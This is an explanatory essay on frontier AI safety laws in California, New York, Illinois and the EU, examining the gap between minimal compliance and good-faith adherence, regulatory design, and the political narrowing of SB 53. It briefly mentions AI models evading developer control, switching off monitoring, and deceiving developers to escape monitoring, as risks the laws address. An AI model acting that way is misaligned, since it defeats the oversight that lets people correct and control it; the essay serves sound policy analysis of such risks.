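# Minimal compliance and good faith under flexible AI safety laws

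## What is a specification gap in an AI safety law?

Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable AI models, and the European Union has begun to apply its AI Act to them. The four laws aim to keep these models from causing severe harm. They require developers to assess and manage the risks and to report on that work, but mostly let them decide how.

One duty in California's SB 53 shows how much room a law can leave developers. Each large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, a document that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by evading its developer's control. The framework must cover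 ten subjects, including how the developer "approaches" using third parties to assess these risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. The framework provision, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, gives no further detail about using third parties.

Suppose one developer writes that it decides case by case whether to bring in outside experts, and then decides against it every time. Another gives independent testers a month with each new model, publishes what they find, and delays the release until it has fixed the worst problems. Both comply with the plain words of SB 53, which requires them to describe their approach and follow it. When the first developer releases a model, it must disclose how far outside evaluators took part, so the public will learn that none did, but the statute allows this. A law firm's client alert, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois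 Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), likewise describes the duty as a policy commitment that the developer sets out for itself, not an order to hire an auditor.

Those two developers illustrate a specification gap, which is the difference between what a law's text requires and what its purpose would need. The gap exists because the text does not settle what counts as adequate. The first developer practises minimal compliance, which means doing the least that anyone could read the text to require. Good-faith adherence means choosing measures because they serve the law's purpose, including where the text does not compel them. The second developer seems to be an example but might not be, because the definition depends on the developer's reasons. A company might hire outside testers because a big customer insists on it. Outsiders can often see minimal compliance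 but mostly have to infer good faith.

(SB 53 itself uses the words "good faith" more narrowly. A developer that makes a misleading statement about its risks escapes liability if it spoke in good faith and reasonably. That protects honest mistakes and has no bearing on how much safety work anyone does.)

All of this assumes that the law's purpose is clear, which is debatable. SB 53's official name is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. If transparency is its whole purpose, then the developer that openly did nothing has served that purpose, and the gap nearly disappears. But the act's findings suggest a wider purpose. In the full text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models)* (2025), the legislature states that it intends more transparency, but that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due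 care", in proportion to the foreseeable risks. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the amended version of New York's law, has almost the same sentence. So legislators in both states were counting on care that they evidently knew the enforceable sections do not require.

### Four ways to regulate a hazard

How wide the gap can get depends on the kind of regulation. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort regulation by the stage of a firm's work it targets: planning, action or output. One of their cases, contaminated meat, is useful for comparing the three kinds because people can't see or smell most of the bacteria on raw chicken.

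A prescriptive rule specifies the steps a firm must take. It might require every poultry plant to chill each bird to a stated temperature within a stated number of hours, and an inspector would need a thermometer and a clock to check compliance. A performance standard sets the required result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. The plant could chill the birds, rinse them or redesign its line, as long as no more than a stated share of sampled birds carry salmonella.

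Management-based regulation requires a firm to assess its risks, write its own plan and follow it. The US Department of Agriculture adopted this method for meat and poultry in 1996, as Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). The plant maps its process on a flow chart and lists what could go wrong at each stage. It picks the points at which it can control a hazard and sets its own limit for each one. It writes down how often it will check the limits and what it will do when something exceeds them. Inspectors may read the plan and the records and take their own samples, but the plant needs no approval before it starts.

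Finally, a disclosure duty would require the plant to print its contamination rate on the packet. A plant with a high rate would still comply if the label was accurate.

A prescriptive rule leaves little specification gap. If the required temperature is too high, people may still fall ill even though every plant complies, but that is an error in the rule and gives the plant no latitude. A performance standard leaves some latitude in which birds to test, how many, and on what day. Management-based regulation leaves much more, since a plant could write a weak plan, with lax limits at few points, and follow it exactly. A duty only to disclose doesn't require any level of safety.

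Coglianese and Lazer explain that a plant can violate the meat rules by shipping contaminated food, whatever its plan says. The state AI laws penalize missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the developer's own framework, but not releasing a dangerous model in itself.

Disclosure is also harder to classify than the chicken label suggests. Coglianese and Lazer treat a duty to publish as a goal in itself when it is meant to inform the public, and as an elementary form of management-based regulation when it is meant to make managers pay attention and change what they do. SB 53 plausibly has both aims, which is one reason people can disagree about whether a thin but honest framework fulfils it.

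Coglianese later applied the argument to AI with Crum in *Leashes, not guardrails*, which favours management-based regulation because the technology is too varied and changes too fast for fixed rules. The paper compares this kind of regulation to a dog's leash, which lets the dog roam but protects passers-by only while someone holds the handle firmly. Under a management-based AI law, the developer provides most of that control.

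### The four laws

New York and Illinois modelled their laws on California's, and the definitions are nearly identical. All three laws cover a developer once it trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, or elementary calculations. Every covered developer must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents, which the laws define as four kinds of event. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also write a framework and follow it.

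The EU's duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the law presumes such risk above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, though the Commission is reviewing that threshold. Providers of these models must notify the Commission, assess and mitigate the risks, report incidents and protect the models against intrusion. Following a voluntary Code of Practice is one way to show compliance. The EU rules also cover a broader range of harms than the state laws. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

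| Law | Who is covered | Dates | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Main type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; framework duty only above $500 million revenue | In force since 1 January 2026 | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | Management-based, with disclosure duties |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same thresholds | In force from 1 January 2027 | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports and may write rules | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Management-based, with disclosure duties |
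| Illinois, SB 315 | Same thresholds | In force from 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Management-based, with disclosure duties and a yearly outside audit |
| EU AI Act, duties for models with systemic risk | Providers of such models, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Management-based |

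The Illinois entries follow the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and the EU fines come from the European Commission's *Article 101*. Models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

The caps differ considerably in size. For a company with exactly $500 million in annual revenue, the Californian maximum for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue. As the company grows, this share shrinks, while the European maximum increases.

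"Management-based" only loosely describes the state laws. Developers below the revenue threshold have only disclosure duties. For large developers, California and Illinois require a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" the ten subjects, while New York's amended text requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. New York's wording should produce longer documents, but like the other two states' laws, it doesn't set a level of safety.

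### Rules and standards

Lawyers also distinguish rules from standards, a distinction that cuts across the four types. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, defines it by timing. A rule gets its content before people act, and a standard gets its content afterwards, when someone applies it to what they did. "Chill to four degrees within six hours" is a rule, whereas "Take reasonable care that the meat is safe" is a standard, and the plant learns exactly what it meant when a court decides its case. A performance standard with a number in it is a rule in this sense, despite its name.

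Kaplow's later encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), separates this question of timing from the question of how detailed a law is. The distinction matters for AI laws because vague wording does not by itself make a law a standard. A standard needs somebody to supply the missing content later, and under the state laws it is hard to say who that would be.

New York's original bill, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* described it while it awaited the governor's decision, prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A court would have decided what counted as unreasonable. The amended text contains no such prohibition. An attorney general can still sue a developer for breaking its framework, and a judge might find some framework so empty that it does not "describe" anything. But the statutes give no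 obvious ground for suing a developer that honestly follows a framework that demands too little. In practice the developer decides what is adequate, at least until New York's new office uses its power to write rules, and the text granting that power refers more to reporting and publication than to safety measures.

The EU's duties are closer to true standards. The European Commission's *Recital 114*, one of the explanatory passages that precede the AI Act's articles, refers to an "adequate level" of cybersecurity and to continuously assessing and mitigating systemic risks. Those terms are as open as anything in SB 53, but the Commission can decide that a provider's protection was inadequate and fine it for negligence. The European Commission's *General FAQ* notes that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so the Court has the final say. A European provider that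 does the minimum therefore risks the Commission or the Court later reading the text more strictly than it did.

### Violations, weak enforcement and loopholes

People tend to call any disappointing result of a law a "gap" or a "loophole", so those words cover several different problems. The outside-testing duty can illustrate them.

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. If the framework promises independent tests before every release, and the developer releases a model without them, it has violated the law, so the text has no gap here. If the Attorney General never finds out, or lacks the staff to bring a case, the problem is weak enforcement, because no one else can sue for the penalty. If a developer earned $450 million last year, the framework duty does not apply to it, however dangerous its models are. That is a loophole in the law's scope, which legislators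 could close by lowering the revenue threshold.

A specification gap remains after all of those repairs. Even if the law plainly covered the company that decided against outside testers every time, and the Attorney General had unlimited staff, the company would still be in compliance. Only a change in what the duty requires, or in who judges whether it has been met, would alter that result.

A developer that uses the specification gap to fill its framework with phrases such as "where appropriate" also makes later enforcement harder, because a framework written that way is very hard to violate.

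Minimal compliance is therefore lawful. SB 53 makes this explicit for transparency reports, where a developer is "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed industry best practice (text as reproduced by Public.Law).

Minimal compliance is not, by itself, evidence of bad intent. California's legal minimum is low partly because politicians lowered it. SB 53 succeeded SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the new law dropped several of the earlier bill's provisions: yearly independent audits, a mandatory ability to shut a model down completely, safety protocols before training could begin, and fines of up to 10% of computing cost for a first violation. A developer that goes without a yearly audit in California is using a freedom that the legislature left it after a long public argument.

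A thin framework can also have more ordinary explanations. Breaking any promise in the document could be a violation, so a cautious lawyer may strike out commitments that the engineers intend to keep, and the company then does more than it promises. Or the company may have considered outside testing and concluded in good faith that the money would buy more safety elsewhere. Readers can rarely tell which of these happened from the framework alone.

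Minimal compliance also does not protect a developer from all liability. SB 53 adds its duties to those under other laws and leaves existing remedies in place, according to AGORA's copy of the act. A developer that did only what the statute required could still face a negligence claim after an accident, and the court would ask whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

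## What is the least a developer can do and still comply with California's SB 53?

A large developer could probably comply with SB 53 by writing a few pages that address ten subjects in general terms, keeping the few commitments they contain, filing some short reports and not lying about anything material. None of this would require it to run a particular test, reach a particular result or hold back a dangerous model.

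The text is precise about paperwork. As Public.Law reproduces section 22757.12, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and review it at least once a year. By the day it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a transparency report. Part of this report consists of basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and a way for the public to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow the framework. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, a large developer also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models. (A separate duty covers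 critical safety incidents.)

The text is much less precise about substance, leaving the developer to decide which capabilities count as dangerous, how to test for them, how well a safeguard has to work and whether anyone outside the company checks. The transparency report covers the assessments the developer conducted under its own framework, so a developer that plans few assessments will have little to summarise.

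*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that nothing in the law prevents a developer from publishing a framework that simply says it does nothing to manage catastrophic risks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) gave that reading some support in its September analysis of the bill, which describes developers as having to explain "whether and how" they manage these risks. But the bill defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A page announcing that the company has no protocols hardly fits this definition, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty from a developer that fails to publish a "compliant document". An outright refusal would therefore be risky, while a thin set of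 protocols would be much safer and cost little more.

### A thin framework and a substantial one

The table shows what two developers might write under four of the ten subjects. Both developers, their entries and all the numbers are invented.

| Subject | Thin entry | Substantial entry |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Senior staff consider whether a new model could pose a catastrophic risk, using the information they find relevant. | A model crosses our biology threshold if novices using it score 20 percentage points higher on a laboratory planning test than novices using only a search engine. We run the test before every release. |
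| Mitigations | Where we identify a material risk, we apply the safeguards we consider appropriate. | We release a model that crosses the threshold only if its filters block at least 99% of 2,000 test requests for help with weapons. |
| Third parties | We may consult outside experts where we think this would be useful. | Two outside organisations test every new model for four weeks before release, and may publish their findings without our approval. |
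| Internal use | We consider risks from internal use in our usual engineering and security reviews. | Before a model can run code on our systems, we test whether it tries to switch off its monitoring. After that, staff review every monitoring alert within one working day. |

The Attorney General would have the best chance of successfully challenging the thin entry on thresholds. The statute requires the developer to describe how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds", and this entry doesn't define any. But the developer could fix this with one sentence saying, for instance, that a model crosses the threshold when senior staff conclude that it would make a mass-casualty attack much easier. The Attorney General might think this threshold is far too high or too subjective, but the statute sets no level to compare it with.

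The thin entry on internal use is also flawed, because it never mentions the risk of a model circumventing oversight, which the statute expressly includes in that item. An extra sentence would again fix the omission, and the Attorney General could not then insist on the monitoring test or the one-day reviews.

The thin entry on mitigations is harder to challenge. If the developer identified a material risk and applied no safeguard, the Attorney General could argue that it had broken its own framework. If it added a weak filter and considered that appropriate, there would be no obvious case unless, say, internal emails showed that nobody at the company believed the filter worked. The entry on third parties is even harder to challenge, because a developer that says it "may" consult experts follows its framework whether or not it consults them.

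The Attorney General could not object to the other developer's numbers either, even if 20 points is too high a threshold or the 2,000 test requests are easy because the developer wrote them itself. But the Attorney General could check whether the developer had kept to its numbers, and sue if it had not.

### Why precise promises are risky

Suppose both developers do the same work in a busy month. Outside testers get three weeks with the new model, the filters block 98.6% of the test requests, and some monitoring alerts wait two days for review. Both release their models anyway. The developer with the substantial framework has broken it three times and could be fined for each violation, while the other has committed no violations, even though its model is equally safe.

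So even a company that takes safety seriously has an incentive to leave its best practices out of the framework or to describe them as things it "typically" does.

It's hard to tell how strong this incentive is. The maximum fine is small for a company this large, and its lawyers may worry more about an investigation and bad publicity. But in a letter reproduced by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations objected that a company could be fined over a "possible paperwork error". They wanted developers to have at least 60 days to correct a violation.

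An earlier draft of the bill required more specific disclosures. According to the July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), developers would have had to describe their protocols "in specific detail", including their testing procedures and how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments. The report at release would have covered how much access outside testers got, whether they were independent, and how the developer limited what they could disclose. If releasing a model would pose a catastrophic risk, the developer would have had to publish its reasons for releasing it anyway.

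By September all of this had gone, and the trade associations' letter thanked legislators for changing "the level of detail required". The final text also contains the words "comply with", whereas the July draft told developers only to write, implement and publish their protocols. So legislators let developers be vaguer while making their promises more plainly binding. (They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which makes a broken promise cheaper.)

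### What discourages a thin framework

The main deterrent to doing the minimum is that developers must publish their frameworks. Anyone can compare them, and customers, journalists, employees and legislators may think less of a company whose framework is less thorough. The summaries in each transparency report add to this pressure by showing whether a developer that wrote it "may" consult outsiders actually did.

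Developers can make redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. These rules make redaction a fairly awkward way to hide a weak framework. But developers don't have to justify vague wording, so one that would rather not reveal its threshold would find it easier never to write one down than to redact it.

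SB 53 bars developers from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, both in the framework and outside it. This ban appears to cover interviews and advertisements, so a developer with a thin framework can't safely tell customers that it runs rigorous tests when it doesn't.

A developer can still comply while saying nothing about catastrophic risk outside the documents SB 53 requires. In the comments under *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online summary of the law, one reader argued that the ban on false or misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid discussing catastrophic risk at all. The summary's author replied that the required frameworks and model reports force companies to discuss it. The reader answered that companies can still protect themselves by staying silent in podcasts and blog posts. Both seem right, but the author's reply works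 only if the required documents have to be reasonably detailed. The author thought they probably did, but said this would depend on how the state implements the law.

A developer can discard a commitment just by publishing an updated policy, as ARI's paper points out, but after any material change it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law sets no standard for a good justification, so "our competitors do not do this" might suffice. The 30-day window might also let a developer drop a commitment, release a model a few days later and publish the change three weeks after that. The Attorney General would presumably reply that the published version binds the company until it publishes another, but the text doesn't clearly settle the matter.

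SB 53 encourages developers to go beyond the minimum in their transparency reports, but section 22757.12 offers no legal protection or other benefit for doing so. The framework must describe how the developer approaches incorporating recognised standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A developer could meet this requirement by writing that it takes them into account.

### Does New York's wording narrow the gap?

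Not everyone considers the amended RAISE Act's requirement to describe "in detail" how a developer "handles" the ten subjects an important difference from SB 53. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two acts, treats the framework requirements as copied from California and does not list this wording among the differences.

The wording could still matter in court. "We may consult outside experts where we think this would be useful" describes an approach, but hardly in detail. "Handles" also suggests something the developer actually does, and a company with little or no practice would struggle to describe one at length. The findings at the start of the act would help an attorney general who wanted to argue this. In the New York State Senate's text, legislators complain that some developers publish too little, and they call for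 "standardized, and objective disclosures".

But a developer can describe its procedures in detail without making them strict. It could expand the thin entry on outside experts to say that the head of safety decides within ten days of the end of training whether to consult anyone, weighs the cost, the delay and the risk of leaks, and records the decision in a memo. That would probably comply with New York's law, and the head of safety could still refuse every time. The law's wording limits vague writing much more than it limits weak safeguards. It might even encourage lenient procedures, because each added detail is another commitment the developer could break.

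New York's new office may matter more than the adjectives in the law. A California developer can change the quarterly schedule for its summaries of internal risk to another reasonable one by specifying it in writing, while in New York the office has to agree. The office might also use its rule-writing power to define "in detail". According to Cooley, California gave no agency a comparable power. But New York removed its special protections for whistleblowers, while California kept some for employees who work on these risks. In California, an employee who knows that the head of safety's memo is a formality is therefore better placed to tell the authorities.

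Large companies will often fall under both California's and New York's laws, and Cooley thinks a single approach to compliance is feasible. If companies write one framework to meet New York's stricter wording, readers in California will get the same level of detail.

### Is disclosure enough?

Many of SB 53's critics read the law in much the same way and object to it for that reason. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* rates the act against ten principles for governing AI, and finds its coverage partial on three, vague on five and absent on two. Safety and accountability are among the five rated vague, because the act does not prohibit any release or require an independent audit. Some of the low ratings are not very informative, because they concern matters, such as training data, that the act was not meant to regulate.

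The Stanford Law School essay *California's Disclosure Gambit* makes the better argument, which is that developers have to describe what they do but don't have to prove that it works. The act does not define an adequate assessment, and a developer may release a model that fails the tests it chose, unless its own framework rules that out. The developer decides whether to include such a promise. ARI's paper adds that SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it discovers in a model already in use.

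The bill's supporters wanted a law of this kind. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee, said developers "will be defining their own safety protocols", which they must then publish and follow, as Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, describes the bill as turning leading companies' voluntary commitments into duties for the whole industry. Wiener's office concedes that the disclosures are "more high level" than those the EU requires, but notes that European developers send their plans privately to a government agency, while California developers must publish theirs.

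Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and supported the bill, argued in a letter to the committee that without such a law developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. SB 53 doesn't forbid those cuts. A developer that weakens its framework only has to publish and justify the change, so Anthropic's argument depends on publicity being enough to deter developers.

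Other defenders see the law mainly as a way to gather evidence. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts who recommended a "trust but verify" approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains how SB 53 applies this approach. Legislators may entrench bad rules if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore trusts companies to design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies some means of checking. Later laws can build on what everyone learns. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, similarly calls mandated transparency "the right starting point".

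This is a reasonable defence of a law that sets no level of safety, but thin frameworks undermine it. Legislators would learn something useful if a developer wrote that it never uses outside testers, but if it writes that it "may" use them, they learn almost nothing until its transparency reports come out. Those reports might contain only a short summary. A developer that complies this minimally serves the law's transparency purpose almost as badly as its safety purpose.

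Legislators also dropped a requirement in the July amendments for yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own protocols. Yet the experts had warned in their report, in a passage that ARI quotes, that "Transparency alone is insufficient" without independent verification. Wiener predicted in February 2026 that audit provisions could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). But Newsom has since signed two laws that set up a framework for independent AI audits and a state registry of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

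Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that one choice California faces in implementing SB 53 is how detailed frameworks should be. State officials have no general power to write rules, so they would probably have to make that choice by publishing guidance or by suing a developer whose framework lacks detail.

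## Why do legislators leave the technical requirements open?

California's legislators could have written numbers like those in the substantial framework above into SB 53, for example by requiring every large developer to run a named biology test and to hold back any model whose filters blocked less than 99% of dangerous requests. There are good reasons not to do this, but they don't justify leaving the technical requirements as open as SB 53 does. Much of the additional openness came from political bargaining.

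### Developers know more than the state

Suppose a legislature wants developers to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and writes the test procedure into law. The result will depend heavily on elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do, for example by giving it software tools, rewording the questions or training it further. A model that cannot answer the questions on its own may answer them once it has a search engine. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Principles to Rules* that the best techniques differ between models, and that a developer's own staff are best placed to find them. The techniques also change quickly, so a procedure that was demanding when legislators voted for it could be far too easy to satisfy two years later.

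This is a strong argument for letting developers choose their test methods, but it does little to justify letting them choose how much to reveal. Schuett and colleagues considered how specific the law should be about each of nine safety practices. They thought requirements for testing models should stay fairly abstract for now, while security requirements could be somewhat more specific because national security experts already know a lot about protecting secrets. They thought reporting requirements should be quite specific, because it's relatively clear what information governments need and because companies have commercial reasons to withhold it.

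SB 53 is also vague about reporting. Legislators took out the July 2025 draft's question about how much access outside testers had. The state's lack of expertise can't explain that change, because asking the question doesn't require an understanding of virology.

### AI varies too much for uniform rules

According to Coglianese and Lazer, management-based regulation works better than the alternatives when firms differ a lot and results are hard to measure. The state can prescribe a method if firms are similar enough for it to suit them all, and it can set a performance standard if it can measure the result it wants at a reasonable cost.

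Coglianese and Crum argue that AI meets both conditions. A self-driving car can hit a pedestrian, a social media feed can push a teenager towards self-harm, and hiring software can favour men, and no single design rule would prevent all three. Even a rule aimed at one harm can fail. If the state bans developers from using race as a variable, a model may still learn to discriminate by race through postcodes. They allow for exceptions where the task is narrow. A regulator could put AI-assisted brakes through the same test as any other brakes, or require chatbots to give a crisis line number when a user asks how to hurt themselves.

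The frontier laws deal with little of this variety, though. They cover a small number of companies that train broadly similar models, and the state laws deal with a short list of catastrophes. These companies differ from each other much less than a poultry plant differs from a juice factory. The variation is in how people use the models and what the next model will be able to do.

A better reason for flexibility here is that results are hard to measure. An inspector can count how many chickens carry salmonella, but the Attorney General can't wait for incidents that each kill more than 50 people and then count them. A performance standard for catastrophic risk would have to measure something else, such as how many test requests a filter blocks, and that might not reflect the danger.

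Both papers argue that the state must stay actively involved when rules are flexible. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that regulators have to intervene at several stages of a firm's work, partly because people disagree about what "good management" is. Coglianese and Crum warn that without continuing oversight firms may just "go through the motions", and they think some form of auditing is necessary. Their case for management-based regulation therefore supports a law closer to Illinois's, which requires a yearly audit, than to California's.

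### What legal detail costs

Kaplow argues that a rule takes more effort to create than a standard, because somebody has to work out the right content in advance. A standard takes more effort to apply, because each company has to work out what it requires and a court or agency has to do so again when it judges the company's conduct. A rule therefore saves effort overall if the same situation comes up often enough.

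Some invented numbers show how this might apply to AI. Suppose a detailed testing rule costs $4.5 million more to write than a standard such as "test adequately", but saves $150,000 in advice and argument each time a developer releases a model. The rule breaks even after 30 releases, which takes 18 months if five developers each release four models a year. If the test becomes obsolete after 12 months, the savings never cover the extra cost of writing the rule, and the state has to write a new one.

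Kaplow's argument favours standards for model testing, where the answers change quickly, and rules for things that stay the same, such as the format of a report or the deadline for an incident notice. SB 53 divides them roughly this way. But Kaplow assumes that someone will eventually bear the expense of applying the standard, and SB 53 gives no court or agency the job of deciding whether a developer's tests were adequate. California therefore avoided the expense of writing a rule without taking on the expense of applying a standard.

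### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues propose that lawmakers begin with high-level principles, such as a duty to reduce the risks from frontier AI to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent third parties should then closely watch how developers carry them out. Before each release, a developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices, and they would need the power to correct practices that fall short. The state should also urgently hire people who can judge the developers' work. As good practices emerge and regulators learn, the principles should gradually give way to specific rules.

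The paper lists seven assumptions behind this advice and says that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if some of them are wrong. It dates from 2024, so the assumptions need checking again.

| Assumption | Does it hold in late 2026? |
|---|---|
| The risks are poorly understood and change quickly | Yes. Models have advanced a great deal since 2024 |
| Many safety practices are still new | Partly. Large developers now commonly use capability thresholds, but have no agreed levels for them |
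| Developers are best placed to improve safety practices | Probably. Outsiders still depend on them for access to unreleased models |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Yes. Competition still rewards early release |
| Regulators lack expertise and information | Largely, though the EU has given its AI Office the job of supervising these models |
| Regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules | Plausible, but California has hardly tested it |
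| Developers can cope with legal uncertainty | Yes, for those above the $500 million revenue threshold |

The second assumption has weakened the most. In its July 2025 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described capability thresholds as "ubiquitous" among developers of these models. If all developers already set thresholds, a law could at least require each one to state its own in a form that outsiders can test, even if nobody knows the right level.

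The assumption about judging practices matters most for California. It's easier to tell that a safety case is bad than to write a good testing manual, but this only helps if somebody can reject the bad safety case. SB 53 omits both the proposal's opening principle and its close oversight, so anyone who cites Schuett and colleagues' paper to defend the law's openness leaves out part of what they recommend. The EU's duties are considerably nearer to their recommendations.

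The sequence isn't inevitable either. The paper notes that American nuclear regulation went roughly the other way, starting with concrete rules written by in-house experts and later adopting a more principle-based approach. It also acknowledges that misaligned incentives are a problem under both approaches, since a company that can't be trusted to interpret a principle may also be good at gaming a rule.

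### How politics narrowed the law

SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, was stricter than SB 53 but not always more precise. *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that the bill, as first written, would have made developers determine before release that a model "lacks hazardous capabilities". The version that reached Newsom relied heavily on open terms, requiring developers to take "reasonable" measures and barring them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable" risk. But it would also have created a Board of Frontier Models to issue guidance and set standards for auditors. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), the September analysis of the later bill, describes these provisions and reproduces the veto message.

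Newsom's main complaint in that message was about the bill's scope, and he said little against its open terms. He wrote that the bill, by covering only the largest and most expensive models, could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller models became just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions. He wanted regulation based more on evidence, but agreed that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face severe, enforceable consequences.

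SB 53 does little to address the complaint about scope. It still covers models based on the computing power used to train them, and it adds a revenue threshold that leaves out more companies. The trade associations that opposed the bill made this point, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with powerful models. SB 53 dropped the earlier bill's board, its ban on unreasonably risky releases and its audits.

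Legislators narrowed SB 53 again between July and September 2025, and the committee says they did so to address opponents' concerns. The July text required developers to report any unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, as a critical safety incident. The final text requires this only if the access results in death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring now counts as a critical safety incident only if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Legislators also removed the July requirement to report when a model first crossed one of the developer's own danger thresholds.

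These cuts are hard to reconcile with the argument from ignorance. If the state knows too little to write technical rules, it should want to hear about thefts and near misses so it can learn enough to write those rules later.

The final September version of the law cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Under the July amendments, the $10 million maximum applied only to a developer that knowingly created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe, and had done so before. A first violation of that kind carried at most $1 million. An unknowing violation that endangered nobody carried at most $10,000, and the developer had 30 days to fix a first one. The final version has a single limit of $1 million, with the amount depending on severity, so it's more lenient towards the worst repeat offenders but potentially harsher on lesser violations. This gives a company worried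 about paperwork errors more reason to write vaguely.

Losing the audits may have mattered more. Auditors would have had to check whether a developer had followed its protocol and list any passages too unclear for them to tell. A provision that the company "may consult outside experts where useful" would likely have been listed. The auditors couldn't have ordered the developer to do more, but the Attorney General would have received a summary each year.

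A legislator could reasonably reply that the alternative to a weak law was no law. SB 1047 had passed the legislature but never became law. SB 53 won Anthropic's support and, according to Lima-Strong, Meta called it "a positive step", while some trade groups still urged Newsom to veto it. Nobody can know whether he would have signed the July version. But this is a political defence of the compromise, and it doesn't show that the missing requirements were technically impossible to write.

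### Precise laws have gaps too

Legislators can't close the specification gap by adding more detail. *The governance misspecification problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that lawmakers often can't write what they really want into a rule, so they write a proxy that is easier to define and check. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour, for example, is a proxy for safe driving. It's much easier to enforce than "drive safely", although some people drive dangerously at 50 and safely at 60. The paper calls a rule misspecified when its proxy no longer serves its purpose.

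Technical requirements written into rules can become outdated, as they did in American export controls on supercomputers. The government wanted to keep powerful computers from countries that might use them to design weapons, and in 1991 it defined a supercomputer as one that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed. Officials raised the threshold repeatedly, and by 2000 it was 85 billion operations per second, more than 400 times the original figure. By then buyers could link cheap machines into clusters that exceeded any limit, but the government kept using the measure until 2006.

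The threshold of 10²⁶ operations in the state AI laws is a proxy of the same kind. It stands for something like "a model capable enough to be dangerous", and it's useful because a developer can usually tell before training whether it will cross the line. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. The paper gives the example of a simple image classifier that cost $1,000 to train to a given accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021. As this continues, models below the threshold will be able to do what only models above it can do today, and their developers will owe nothing under these laws. (That is a loophole in scope, but it has the same cause.)

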